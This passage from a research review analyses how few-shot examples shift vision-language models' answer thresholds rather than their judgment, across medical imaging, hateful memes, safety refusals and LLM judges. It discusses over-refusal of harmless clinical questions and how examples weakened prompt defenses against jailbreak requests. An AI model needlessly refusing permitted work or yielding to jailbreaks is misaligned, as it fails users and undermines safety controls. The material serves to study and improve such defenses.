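Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of each class in the examples and, for most datasets, in the test. This rules out always giving the same answer as an explanation, since that would score only 14% on the seven kinds of skin lesion, but a shift in threshold could still explain the gains. For instance, GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images rose from 77% to 90%. A model that catches 55% of tumours and almost never raises a false alarm would score 77%, with a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 1.16. Changing c to zero while keeping d′ the same would raise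 its score to 90%. A bias of that size is plausible, since Zhou's building inspector had a stronger one.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues put up to 50 unsolved questions into a single request, with no solved examples, and Gemini's accuracy rose substantially on several datasets. This suggests that some of the benefit of examples doesn't require answers. They attribute the gain partly to the model seeing what the images and classes in the set are like, and partly to its own earlier answers serving as examples.

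The two open-weight models in the study, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not improve with examples. Some of the open models that Dogan's team tested two years later did improve, though usually only slightly.

### Hateful memes

Multimodal models tend to let hateful memes through. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, models given no examples used the label "hateful" too rarely and so missed many hateful memes. The errors seem to come from judgment rather than perception. An analysis of Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses found that it had read the text and understood the image but misjudged the implied hate. Examples could therefore help just by making a model more likely to use the label "hateful".

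Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, wrote a prompt containing a definition of hate speech and rules for judging the image and caption together. They added four or eight solved memes that looked like the query, half hateful and half harmless. They tested Gemini Pro Vision on two sets from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a collection in which many memes are hateful only when the picture and words are read together.

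| Examples | Accuracy, 1,000 memes | AUROC, 1,000 memes | Accuracy, 2,000 memes | AUROC, 2,000 memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.10 | 70.04 | 70.70 | 69.10 |
| 4 | 71.80 | 74.10 | 72.65 | 75.53 |
| 8 | 72.90 | 73.89 | 74.05 | 76.34 |

Van and Wu give no rates for misses or false alarms, but their AUROC figures partly make up for that. AUROC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher hatefulness score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the memes, so it can't raise AUROC. The rise of more than six points on the larger set is therefore decent evidence that the examples helped the model tell hateful memes from harmless ones. The evidence that eight examples work better than four is weaker. On the smaller set, accuracy rose by a point while AUROC fell slightly, which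 is what a small change in threshold would produce.

There are two reasons for caution. The model writes out its scores as numerical probabilities, so if the examples led it to use a wider range of numbers, there would be fewer ties and AUROC could rise for that reason alone. The model may also have copied the label of the example that looked most like the query, which would be useful to a moderator with a large archive of labelled memes but wouldn't show that the model can understand a new one.

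Three examples without a definition did much less. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four models on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes from the same collection. Their published figures allow a calculation of both kinds of error. For two of the models, the figures with and without examples are consistent:

| Model | Examples | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
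|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 49% | 23% | 64.0% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 43% | 26% | 65.5% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 66% | 14% | 60.0% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 68% | 13% | 59.5% | 0.66 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o mini caught about 15 more hateful memes and wrongly flagged about eight more harmless ones. Its d′ rose by 0.06, about half the standard error of a single d′ in a test of this size, so there is no sign that it got better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. It may have become slightly more likely to answer "hateful", but that change is also small enough to be partly chance. Qwen2-7B hardly changed and still missed two-thirds of the hateful memes.

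The published figures for the other two models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, are inconsistent. Without examples, Claude reportedly caught 37% of the hateful memes and cleared 51% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, only 43% of the memes it flagged would have been hateful, but the published figure is 59%. LLaVA's results with examples are similarly inconsistent, so neither model's comparison is usable.

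The baseline is also flawed, because the prompt that Chowdhury and colleagues call zero-shot includes a sample of the answer format, and the sample's answer is "non-hateful". Their test therefore compares one sample answer, without a picture, against three full examples. If models copy answers from the prompt, the sample could have made them miss more hateful memes in the baseline.

Chowdhury and colleagues put more weight on individual cases. Without examples, LLaVA classified a meme with a photograph of Nazi soldiers as hateful. With three examples, it described the photograph as an old picture of people doing nothing hateful and did not flag the meme. They call this "Example-Induced Bias" and argue that the examples overrode the model's prior knowledge. That may be right, but one meme is weak evidence for it. LLaVA's accuracy without examples was 52%, and a model so close to chance will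 change its answer on many memes after any change to the prompt.

### Refusing medical requests

Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) separate the two effects most clearly in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, a study of refusals. They wanted medical models to refuse harmful requests, such as explaining how to use a scan for insurance fraud. They tested two versions of LLaVA-Med, a model for medical images, on harmful and harmless questions about 660 images. Before each question they put two to 16 text-only examples, written by other models, of a harmful request with a polite refusal.

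The results below are for LLaVA-Med v1, the older version. For d′ and c, a refused harmful request counts as a hit and a refused harmless question counts as a false alarm.

| Refusal examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 1.43 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 1.85 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 1.93 | 0.17 |
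| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 1.98 | 0.54 |

Two examples cut harmful answers by three-quarters, but d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes fraudulent requests from medical ones, was unchanged to two decimal places. The model became much more likely to refuse overall, and it refused almost a third of ordinary clinical questions.

Going from two examples to four, by contrast, made both kinds of error less common. A change of threshold alone cannot do that, so if the difference is more than luck, the model got better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones (each figure averages three random draws of examples, which varied by two to three and a half points). From four examples to 16, the model mostly shifted back towards answering, refusing fewer harmless questions but answering more harmful ones.

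Whether 16 examples are better than four depends on who uses the model. If 100 out of 10,000 questions were harmful, a model given 16 examples instead of four would answer about 19 more of the harmful questions and wrongly refuse about 1,630 fewer of the harmless ones. A hospital might accept that trade-off, depending on what the 19 answers contained.

Examples had less effect on the newer LLaVA-Med v1.5. Two examples lowered its harmful answers from 61.5% to 44.8%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 3.0% to 4.4%. Its d′ rose from 1.58 to 1.83, and adding more examples made little difference.

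Label copying can't fully explain how examples affect refusals. Xue and colleagues also tried prompts in which every example was a harmless question with a helpful answer. A model that only copied labels would then answer every request, but with 16 such examples LLaVA-Med v1 answered fewer harmful requests (60.8%, down from 72.6%) without refusing more harmless ones. Perhaps the examples showed what a normal clinical question looks like, which made abnormal ones easier for the model to detect.

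To limit the needless refusals, Xue and colleagues used a set of four examples that mixed refusals with helpful answers. Including more refusals made the model safer but less helpful, so a developer can adjust the mix to balance the two. The model refused the most requests, both harmful and harmless, when the refusals came last, just before the query. When they came first, it refused the fewest and lost almost all its defence against harmful requests. This looks like recency bias. Xue and colleagues settled on a random order as a compromise.

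These results have some limits as evidence about multimodal judgment. The harm is in the wording of the question, so the model hardly needs the image. The researchers also counted any response containing words such as "Sorry" as a refusal, and examples full of apologies could change a model's phrasing more than its willingness to help.

### Which unsafe examples a developer picks

Harm is harder to spot when the picture and the question are each harmless and only the combination is dangerous. *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for such cases. The model first describes the image in text, then guesses the user's intent with the help of five worked examples, and finally uses that guess to answer. On SIUO, a benchmark of these combinations, the method raised Gemma3-4B's share of safe responses from 28.14% to 62.28%.

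Those five examples include three harmful requests and two harmless ones, all fixed in advance. Na and colleagues then kept the harmless pair and drew the three harmful examples at random. When they used one random trio for the whole test, the safety score averaged 69.46% (±5.5). When they drew a new trio for every question, it averaged 70.95% (±3.45). The gap between the averages is far smaller than the spread, so it isn't good evidence that new draws are better on average. But swapping the three harmful examples for three others can easily move the score by five points, and many papers announce a new defence based on a difference no bigger than that.

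Both random versions beat the fixed examples by seven points or more. But the random trios came from SIUO itself, so they resembled the test questions more closely than a developer's own examples would resemble real traffic.

Na and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that safety generally improved from zero to five. They made the shorter prompts by removing one harmful and one harmless example at a time, so harmful examples made up three-fifths of the five-example prompt, two-thirds of the three-example prompt and all of the one-example prompt. Because the number and mix changed together, the result can't be attributed to either one.

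Written reasoning helped more here than it did in Dogan's tests. Including it in the examples raised the safety score of LLaVA-1.6 from 41% to 52% and that of Gemma3 from 56% to 62%, though Mistral-Small's fell by 1.5 points. It is unclear how much of this reflects better judgment, because a model that treated every request as suspicious would also score well on SIUO. One of the fixed harmful examples is a question about a photograph of a political rally: "What is written on the signs of the people on the left?" The accompanying reasoning describes this as a possible attempt to stir up conflict. A model that applies the same reasoning to other requests will treat many harmless users as suspicious. SIUO also measures helpfulness, and with the SIA method LLaVA's score fell from 92% to 78%, while Gemma's rose slightly.

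### Examples next to a safety instruction

Developers often put a written safety instruction in the prompt alongside examples, and the examples may interfere with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, using text-only models and requests designed to get around their safety training. One instruction gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and the other gave it the task of providing safe answers and refusing harmful requests. The researchers then added three examples, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals.

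In the reported tests, examples strengthened the role instruction and weakened the task instruction. With the task instruction, ordinary examples lowered the share of safe responses by 6.6 percentage points on average, and refusal examples lowered it by 8.7. In the worst case, three ordinary questions and answers lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe responses from 96.5% to 75.3%.

The evidence that examples strengthen the role instruction is much weaker than the evidence that they harm the task instruction. The reported gains of about two points for the role instruction leave out Qwen3-8B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, while the losses for the task instruction include it. With all five models in both averages, the effect of examples on the role instruction is +0.1 points for ordinary examples and −0.9 for refusals. Averages over all four of the study's datasets are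 also slightly negative. A fairer summary is that examples did little to the role instruction on average and often damaged the task instruction. Qwen3-8B-Think became less safe with every combination of instruction and examples, which is worrying because many current models reason in this way.

Wang and colleagues argue that the examples do damage by competing with the task instruction for attention, so the model gives the instruction less weight. A shift in the default answer would explain the effect of ordinary examples more simply, but not the effect of refusal examples used with the task instruction. Three helpful answers in a row might make a model more inclined to help, but refusals should then make it more inclined to refuse, and they made four of the five models less safe. Something other than the labels must be involved, but comparing prompts with and without examples can't identify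 it.

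## Experiments that change the labels of the examples

A more direct test is to keep the number of examples fixed and change only the mix of labels. If the model's answers shift in the same direction, the labels are the likely cause.

Early experiments on text models tested whether the labels need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) swapped the labels consistently, and the models usually did significantly worse. These results are compatible because consistently wrong labels can teach a false rule, while random ones can't. But neither change makes one answer much more common than another, so the results provide little evidence about default answers. To study those, researchers have to make some answers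 more common than others in the examples.

### Skin lesions and collapsed lungs

Xu and colleagues, a team at Stanford, did this with medical images in *BiasICL*. One task was to say whether a skin lesion was malignant, with biopsy results as the answer key. The 104 test images came half from patients with light skin and half from patients with dark skin, and a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. The other task was to say whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. Its 100 test images came half from men and half from women, and half of each group had the label "pneumothorax", the medical term for a collapsed lung. (Software had extracted these labels from radiology reports, so they are less reliable than biopsies.)

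The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now outdated, and recorded the share of test images that each model classified as positive. This share is the model's decision distribution, which Drive-P2D does not report.

In the simplest experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the number of examples constant and raised the share of positive ones. As they did, the number of test images the models called positive rose almost linearly. The test images stayed the same, so the change came from the prompt. However, the team raised the share by choosing different cases, not by relabeling them, so prompts with more malignant answers also contained more pictures of malignant lesions. The models could have learned something about malignancy from those pictures, but better judgment would not make their positive answers keep rising with the share of positive examples.

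Two points fell off the line, both from X-ray prompts in which every example was positive. The log-odds rule gives a reason to expect problems with such prompts. A 75% positive share corresponds to log-odds of +1.1 and a 95% share to +2.9, but at 100% the log-odds are infinite, so a model that treats the share as a base rate could answer "positive" every time.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that this effect can be abrupt in six small text models without post-training. In one task, the models read a short description and answered "dog" or "cat". With balanced labels on its eight examples, Qwen3-8B recognised 86% of the dogs. With seven of the eight labelled "cat" it recognised 42%, and with all eight it recognised none. Liu attributes this to the models treating the answers they have seen as the complete list of permitted answers. This is supported by a test in which the examples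 were labelled with five nonsense words. "Dog" then had a probability below 0.2%, while the nonsense words had a combined probability of 42–67%. Post-training may soften the effect. In the post-trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between balanced and identical labels shrank to 18 points when Liu used the model's normal chat format. Nobody has shown that current multimodal models behave this way, but it seems unwise to give every example in a prompt the same label.

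### Different rates for different patients

Xu and colleagues then used different shares of positive examples for the two patient groups. In most combinations of model and task, the model labeled more test images positive for the group with more positive examples. The gap between groups reached about 30 points for skin tone and about 10 points for sex.

The team suspects that the skin-tone gap is larger because skin tone is easier to see. The models could classify skin tone accurately without any examples, but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray, even with up to 50 examples. GPT-4o doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was better than the other models at recognising sex but linked sex with collapsed lungs less than they did. In a published reply to the paper's reviewers, Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage such links.

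Adding the same number to every image's log-odds could not produce these gaps, so the size of the shift must have depended on something in the picture. The examples did therefore teach the models a rule connecting images to answers, such as "lesions on dark skin are more often malignant". That rule held in the prompt but not in the test set, where both groups had the same malignancy rate. A model can thus learn from examples while its judgments get worse.

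*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) reports a related effect in six open models. In one task, a model sees an image of a person at work and continues a phrase with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. Examples of one gender mostly raised the errors on the other. Majority-label bias would produce this result, because "her" is the only answer in a prompt whose examples all show women. The effect was smaller in image captions and absent when the models answered ordinary questions about the images, whose answers did not depend on gender. It therefore seems to depend more on the answer words than on the people in the pictures.

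### When balanced examples still cause a lean

Balancing the labels did not always prevent a gap between groups. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave both skin-tone groups in the examples the same malignancy rate as the test set and varied only the number of examples. Without examples, GPT-4o called about equal shares of the two groups' lesions malignant. With examples, the share was roughly 10 percentage points higher for dark-skinned patients. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and examples narrowed it modestly. On X-rays, neither model developed a noticeable gap between men and women.

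The cause of GPT-4o's new lean is unknown, but it can't be a difference in label rates, since there was none. When the team used examples from only one skin-tone group, GPT-4o's F1 score rose for dark-skinned patients and fell for light-skinned ones, whichever group the examples came from. (F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of "malignant" answers that are correct.) If the examples had taught GPT-4o what cancer looks like on a particular skin tone, the group in the examples should have benefited most.

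The higher F1 score is also weak evidence of better judgment, because a model can raise its F1 by calling more lesions malignant. When a quarter of the lesions are malignant, a model that calls every lesion malignant scores 0.40, and one that calls none malignant scores zero. GPT-4o's gain for dark-skinned patients could come entirely from the ten-point lean toward "malignant".

These group results come from few images. Each skin-tone group had 52 test images, about 13 of them malignant, so a ten-point gap is about five lesions. The team ran each setting three times with different examples. Reviewers objected to both the number of test images and the number of runs. Xu and colleagues answered that average predictions depend less on the particular test images than accuracy does. That is a fair defence of the result on the share of positive examples, but a weaker defence of the F1 scores. They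 also reported that most, but not all, of the differences they tested were statistically significant.

The team left Claude out of two of the X-ray experiments, on the overall share of positive examples and on balanced examples, because it too often declined to answer. A reviewer wondered whether instructions about demographic fairness had caused the refusals, but the team did not test this. The experiments therefore don't show whether the mix of labels changed the number of refusals, which a hospital would also have to deal with. The team saw the same trends with a few other prompt wordings but did not test the wording systematically. It also put several test questions into one request, so a model's early answers may have influenced its later ones.

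### A judge that accepts too much

In *BiasICL*, positive answers rose fairly steadily with the share of positive examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a much more lopsided response in a judge, a model that grades another model's answers. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a multimodal model, answered questions about short videos. The judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, then compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" to accept it or "No" to reject it. The judge handles only text, so this is indirect evidence about multimodal models.

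The judge saw four solved examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "Yes". Each time, it graded the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people also graded these answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. In the resulting human reference, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

The counts of wrong verdicts are enough to calculate d′ and c. Here a hit is a correct acceptance, and a negative c indicates a bias toward accepting.

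| Benchmark | "Yes" examples out of 4 | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.84 | −1.12 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
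| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (another set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.71 | −0.91 |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. Its threshold, measured by c, moved a long way toward accepting. The examples had no clear effect on its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, measured by d′, which stayed within the range of the other sets (each d′ value has a standard error of about 0.2). Three "No" examples had almost no effect.

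A benchmark score can therefore rise even when the answers are no better. On the full NExT-QA test, the judge accepted 82% of the video model's answers when given the "Yes"-heavy examples and an average of 55% when given the other sets. A developer would report this acceptance rate as the video model's accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers usually pick good answers as examples, so they are likely to create this skew by accident.

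### Why the opposite skew had so little effect

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased toward "Yes". A skew toward "Yes" adds to this prior bias, whereas a skew toward "No" must first cancel it. The invented example below uses the log-odds rule to show how this would work. The prior bias toward "Yes" is +1.0, examples skewed toward "Yes" add 1.0, and examples skewed toward "No" subtract 1.0. The judge accepts an answer when the sum is above zero.

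| Answer to be graded | Evidence for "Yes" | Sum, balanced examples | Sum, mostly "No" | Sum, mostly "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same words | +2.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Correct, reworded | +0.8 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Correct but vague | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Wrong but close | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.8, wrongly accepted |
| Wrong, same topic | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | +0.4, wrongly accepted |
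| Wrong, unrelated | −3.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With balanced examples, the judge gets every verdict right, with wide margins for the acceptances but narrow margins for two of the rejections. Skewing the examples toward "No" removes the judge's prior bias toward "Yes" and changes no verdict. An equally large skew toward "Yes" doubles the bias and makes the judge wrongly accept two answers. If the judge had no prior bias, the "Yes"-heavy examples would change no verdict, while the "No"-heavy ones would make it reject the reworded and the vague answer. The same set of examples can therefore harm one model's verdicts without affecting another's.

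This matters for safety checks, where "Yes" might mean that it is safe to go ahead. If a model is already biased toward "Yes", a few too many examples labelled "Yes" could make it approve many unsafe actions, while the same number labelled "No" might have little effect.

It is less certain that this is what happened in the experiment. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, so its acceptance rate shows no strong prior bias. The explanation holds only if the judge rejected answers by narrow margins and accepted them by wide ones, as in the table. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities behind the verdicts, so they could not check this. The "No" examples may also have produced no shift at all. The verdicts would look the same if there had been a shift too small to change them, but the probabilities would show the difference.

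The design leaves other explanations open too. Only one set of examples had three "Yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order of examples fixed within each set, but the sets may have ended on different verdicts, so recency bias could have contributed. However, scores with the three other four-example sets were within about 4 points of each other on the full NExT-QA test, so a jump of 27 points is unlikely to be ordinary variation. The finding that the "No"-heavy set had no effect is less certain, because it comes from one set and nobody tried a set with four "No" verdicts.

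Results with one example support the direction of the effect. The two sets with a "Yes" example scored 5 points higher on NExT-QA, and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA, than the two with a "No" example. But scores with one example varied widely, from 53% to 71% on NExT-QA across five examples. If Ahmad and colleagues had tried only the best of the five, they would have reported a gain of 16 points over no examples, but the average gain was 6 points and not statistically significant.

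### Text that contains no answers

Examples add text as well as labels to a prompt, and the text alone may affect the decision. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested this by adding a sentence from Wikipedia to yes-or-no questions about images. They deleted words such as "yes" and "no" from the sentences and discarded any sentence that an automatic check found too similar to the image. In one version of the prompt, they introduced the sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image".

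For each question, they calculated the margin, m = ln P("Yes") − ln P("No"). With two possible answers, this is the same quantity as the log-odds of "Yes". They then compared the margin without the extra sentence, m₀, with the margin after adding it, m₁, and found that a straight line described the change well:

m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b

The slope, a, measures how much of the original margin remains, and b is a constant shift toward one answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, the "possibly related" sentence gave a = 0.55 and b = −1.05. The line accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. With these values, a "Yes" stays a "Yes" only if its original margin was above 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. A "Yes" that had a probability of 80% falls to 43% and becomes a "No".

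As the formula implies, answers close to the boundary changed most. LLaVA changed 42% of its answers to the questions where it had been least certain, compared with 0.1% where it had been most certain. The size of the overall effect is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that 16.5% of LLaVA's answers on POPE flipped in one analysis and 2.3% in another, perhaps because one is based on margins and the other on written answers. The line also fits some models better than others. It explained at least 87% of the variation on every benchmark for InternVL3-8B, but only 42% on one of them for Qwen2-VL-7B.

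These results refine the log-odds rule, which adds terms together without reducing the weight of the evidence. In a test with a neutrally introduced sentence, a constant shift alone explained 76% of the variation in LLaVA's margins, and also allowing the margins to shrink raised this to 92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margins shrink because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among the parts of its input, so extra text leaves less for the image and the question. Even a caption that stated the correct answer reduced the slope to 0.63.

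How far this applies to few-shot prompts depends on where the text is placed. The figures above are for a sentence placed after the question, whereas solved examples come before it. When Wang and colleagues put the sentence before the question, the push nearly vanished (b = −0.04), but the margins still shrank (a = 0.73). They found much the same when they gave four models a conversation history that didn't match the image, which is closer to a set of solved examples. There, the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.83, and b was near zero.

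Irrelevant examples may not push a model toward either answer, but they may still make it easier for skewed labels to do so. For example, a shift of −1.0 from skewed labels does not reverse an answer supported by evidence of +1.3. If a longer prompt reduces that evidence to 73% of its strength, or +0.95, the same shift reverses the answer.

### Renaming the answers

Wang and colleagues also replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False". The "possibly related" sentence lowered LLaVA's share of positive answers on POPE from 47% to 27% with the original words, but the same kind of sentence raised it from 44% to 87% with the new ones. Caution about what was in the picture therefore doesn't explain the shift toward "No", since a cautious model would have chosen "False" more often too. The shift resembles the bias toward the word "No" that Dong and colleagues found in some text models.

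Newer systems still have this problem. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. When the option letters were replaced with numbers or reversed, the decision models changed about 6% of their answers on average, while five general-purpose multimodal models changed about 14%. One decision model, JEV-27B-VL, changed only 2% of its answers with numbers but 14% with reversed letters, which also lowered its accuracy by eight points.

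Accuracy can hide such changes. When numbers replaced letters as labels, the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B gave a different answer to 23% of the questions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.02 points because the new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. An experiment that skews labels should therefore also change their names.

### True and accidental base rates

A model that follows the share of positive examples isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the examples are a fair sample of the cases it will see, their labels are information about the base rate, and a good judge uses it. When the base rate changes from p to q, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds of "danger" should change by

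ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

Reducing the share of dangerous cases from 50% to 5%, for instance, should lower the log-odds by 2.94. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that text models adjust roughly this way when given many flips of a biased coin.

But developers rarely choose examples as a representative sample. They pick clear cases, one of each kind, or whatever is at hand, so the share of each label is accidental. An ordinary prompt doesn't indicate whether that share is representative. In *BiasICL*, a quarter of the test lesions were malignant in every condition, so at most one of the label mixes in the prompts matched the test set, but the models' predictions followed the other mixes too.

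Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the share of positive examples to the share of positive cases the model will face, both overall and within each patient group. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, shows that a model does worse on a class with few examples, and it recommends balancing the examples when one class is naturally rare, as in fraud detection. The two recommendations conflict when dangerous cases are rare.

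Whether balanced examples are appropriate depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that 5% of real cases are dangerous and that a model takes balanced examples to mean a base rate of 50%. Its log-odds of danger are then too high by 2.94, a factor of 19 in the odds, and it will raise many false alarms. This is the right behaviour if missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because the inflated odds have the same effect as weighting the errors correctly. The model is too cautious if a miss is only five times as bad, and not cautious enough if it is 100 times as bad. Balanced examples therefore build in an assumption about the relative harm of the two errors, which the developer may never have thought about.

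Matching the base rate is also hard in practice, because a prompt needs at least 20 examples to represent a rate of 5%. If a developer draws five at random, there is a 77% chance that none of them is dangerous. The prompt then contains only one answer, as it did when Liu's models collapsed. A more mixed sample is still weak evidence of the base rate. Three dangerous cases out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so a model that shifts a long way because of them is overreacting even if the sample is fair.

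A developer who knows the true rate could keep the examples balanced and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) includes such a correction, but only as an upper reference for other methods, because the true rate is usually unknown.

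## Experiments that set a model's expectations against the image

Examples with skewed labels can give a model a new bias. It is less clear whether examples can weaken a bias the model already has. That would be more useful than adding an opposite bias, which often replaces one kind of error with another.

If recognising a peacock adds 3.0 to a model's log-odds of "2" legs over "3", and the visible legs add 2.0 for whichever number the picture shows, the model favours "2" by 5.0 for an ordinary peacock and, wrongly, by 1.0 for a three-legged one. Pushing every answer toward "3" would fix the second answer, but it wouldn't help with a five-legged dog, where the model's expectation favours "4". Halving the effect of recognising the animal gives the right answer for both peacocks. The model still favours "2" by 3.5 for the ordinary one, and it now favours "3" by 0.5 for the three-legged one.

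Halving the lean toward "2" also has a drawback, because a prior bias is useful where the model sees poorly. If the model mistakes an ordinary peacock's tail feather for a leg, the picture adds 2.0 in favor of "3", which the full lean outweighs but half of it does not.

### Safety judgments that ignore the image

Some safety judgments hardly depend on the image. The benchmark MSSBench pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe scene, such as how to run faster in a park or beside a cliff. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the real images and with blanks in their place. On the benchmark's chat questions, the model refused 7.33% of the unsafe cases and about 6% of the safe cases under both conditions. Its d′ was 0.12 with the real images and 0.11 with the blanks. Without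 the images, nothing distinguishes the safe cases from the unsafe ones, so 0.11 is presumably noise, and the real images barely helped the model tell them apart.

That result comes from one older model, and other models depend on the image more. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. When they removed the image or replaced it with an irrelevant one, three models judged 41–64% fewer pairs correctly. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) uses a benchmark whose questions do not reveal the danger, and it also reports worse performance without images, especially on unsafe cases.

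The wording of the request explains part of the difference. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused over 90% of openly harmful written requests regardless of the accompanying image, while harmful images alone rarely led to a refusal. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) points out that when the question already reveals the risk, a correct safety verdict can hide a model's failure to use the image.

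A model may detect a danger in an image and still judge the image safe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also made 60 pairs of images that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that turns red or a crack that appears in a helmet. The three models correctly identified the change in 48 to 51 of the pairs, but judged the safety of both images correctly in only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it had correctly answered the question about what the image showed. A bias toward "safe" can't explain all the errors, since Gemma-3-12B called 22 safe images unsafe and only 15 unsafe images safe. These models often fail to use evidence they have, and examples might help with that.

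### Three-legged peacocks and diamond-shaped stop signs

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) measured how strong such expectations can be. Five leading models of the time correctly answered every question about familiar animals, logos and game boards. When the team altered details, for instance by adding a leg to a dog or a stripe to a logo, the average score was 17%. About three-quarters of the answers to the altered images matched what prior knowledge would suggest.

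In the study that supplied the peacock, Wang and colleagues, a team at Princeton, tested whether examples could change this. They used 1,160 pictures in five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. In 650 ordinary pictures, the expected answer is correct. In the other 510, the team had changed only the detail in question, which produced red tigers and diamond-shaped stop signs. Google's Gemini generated or redrew the ordinary pictures as well, so that signs of editing would not give the altered ones away. Two people who did not know the intended answer had to agree on every picture. (They rejected almost two-thirds of the edited counting pictures, partly because Gemini also has trouble drawing the wrong number of legs.)

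The team tested each model with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. They balanced the labels so that majority-label bias could not explain a gain, and they used about equal numbers of ordinary and conflicting pictures. For each task and number of examples, they drew ten different sets and averaged the results.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on conflicting pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on conflicting pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table gives the changes by task, in percentage points:

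| Task | 8B, conflicting | 8B, ordinary | 32B, conflicting | 32B, ordinary | 235B, conflicting | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | +8.6 | 0.0 | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
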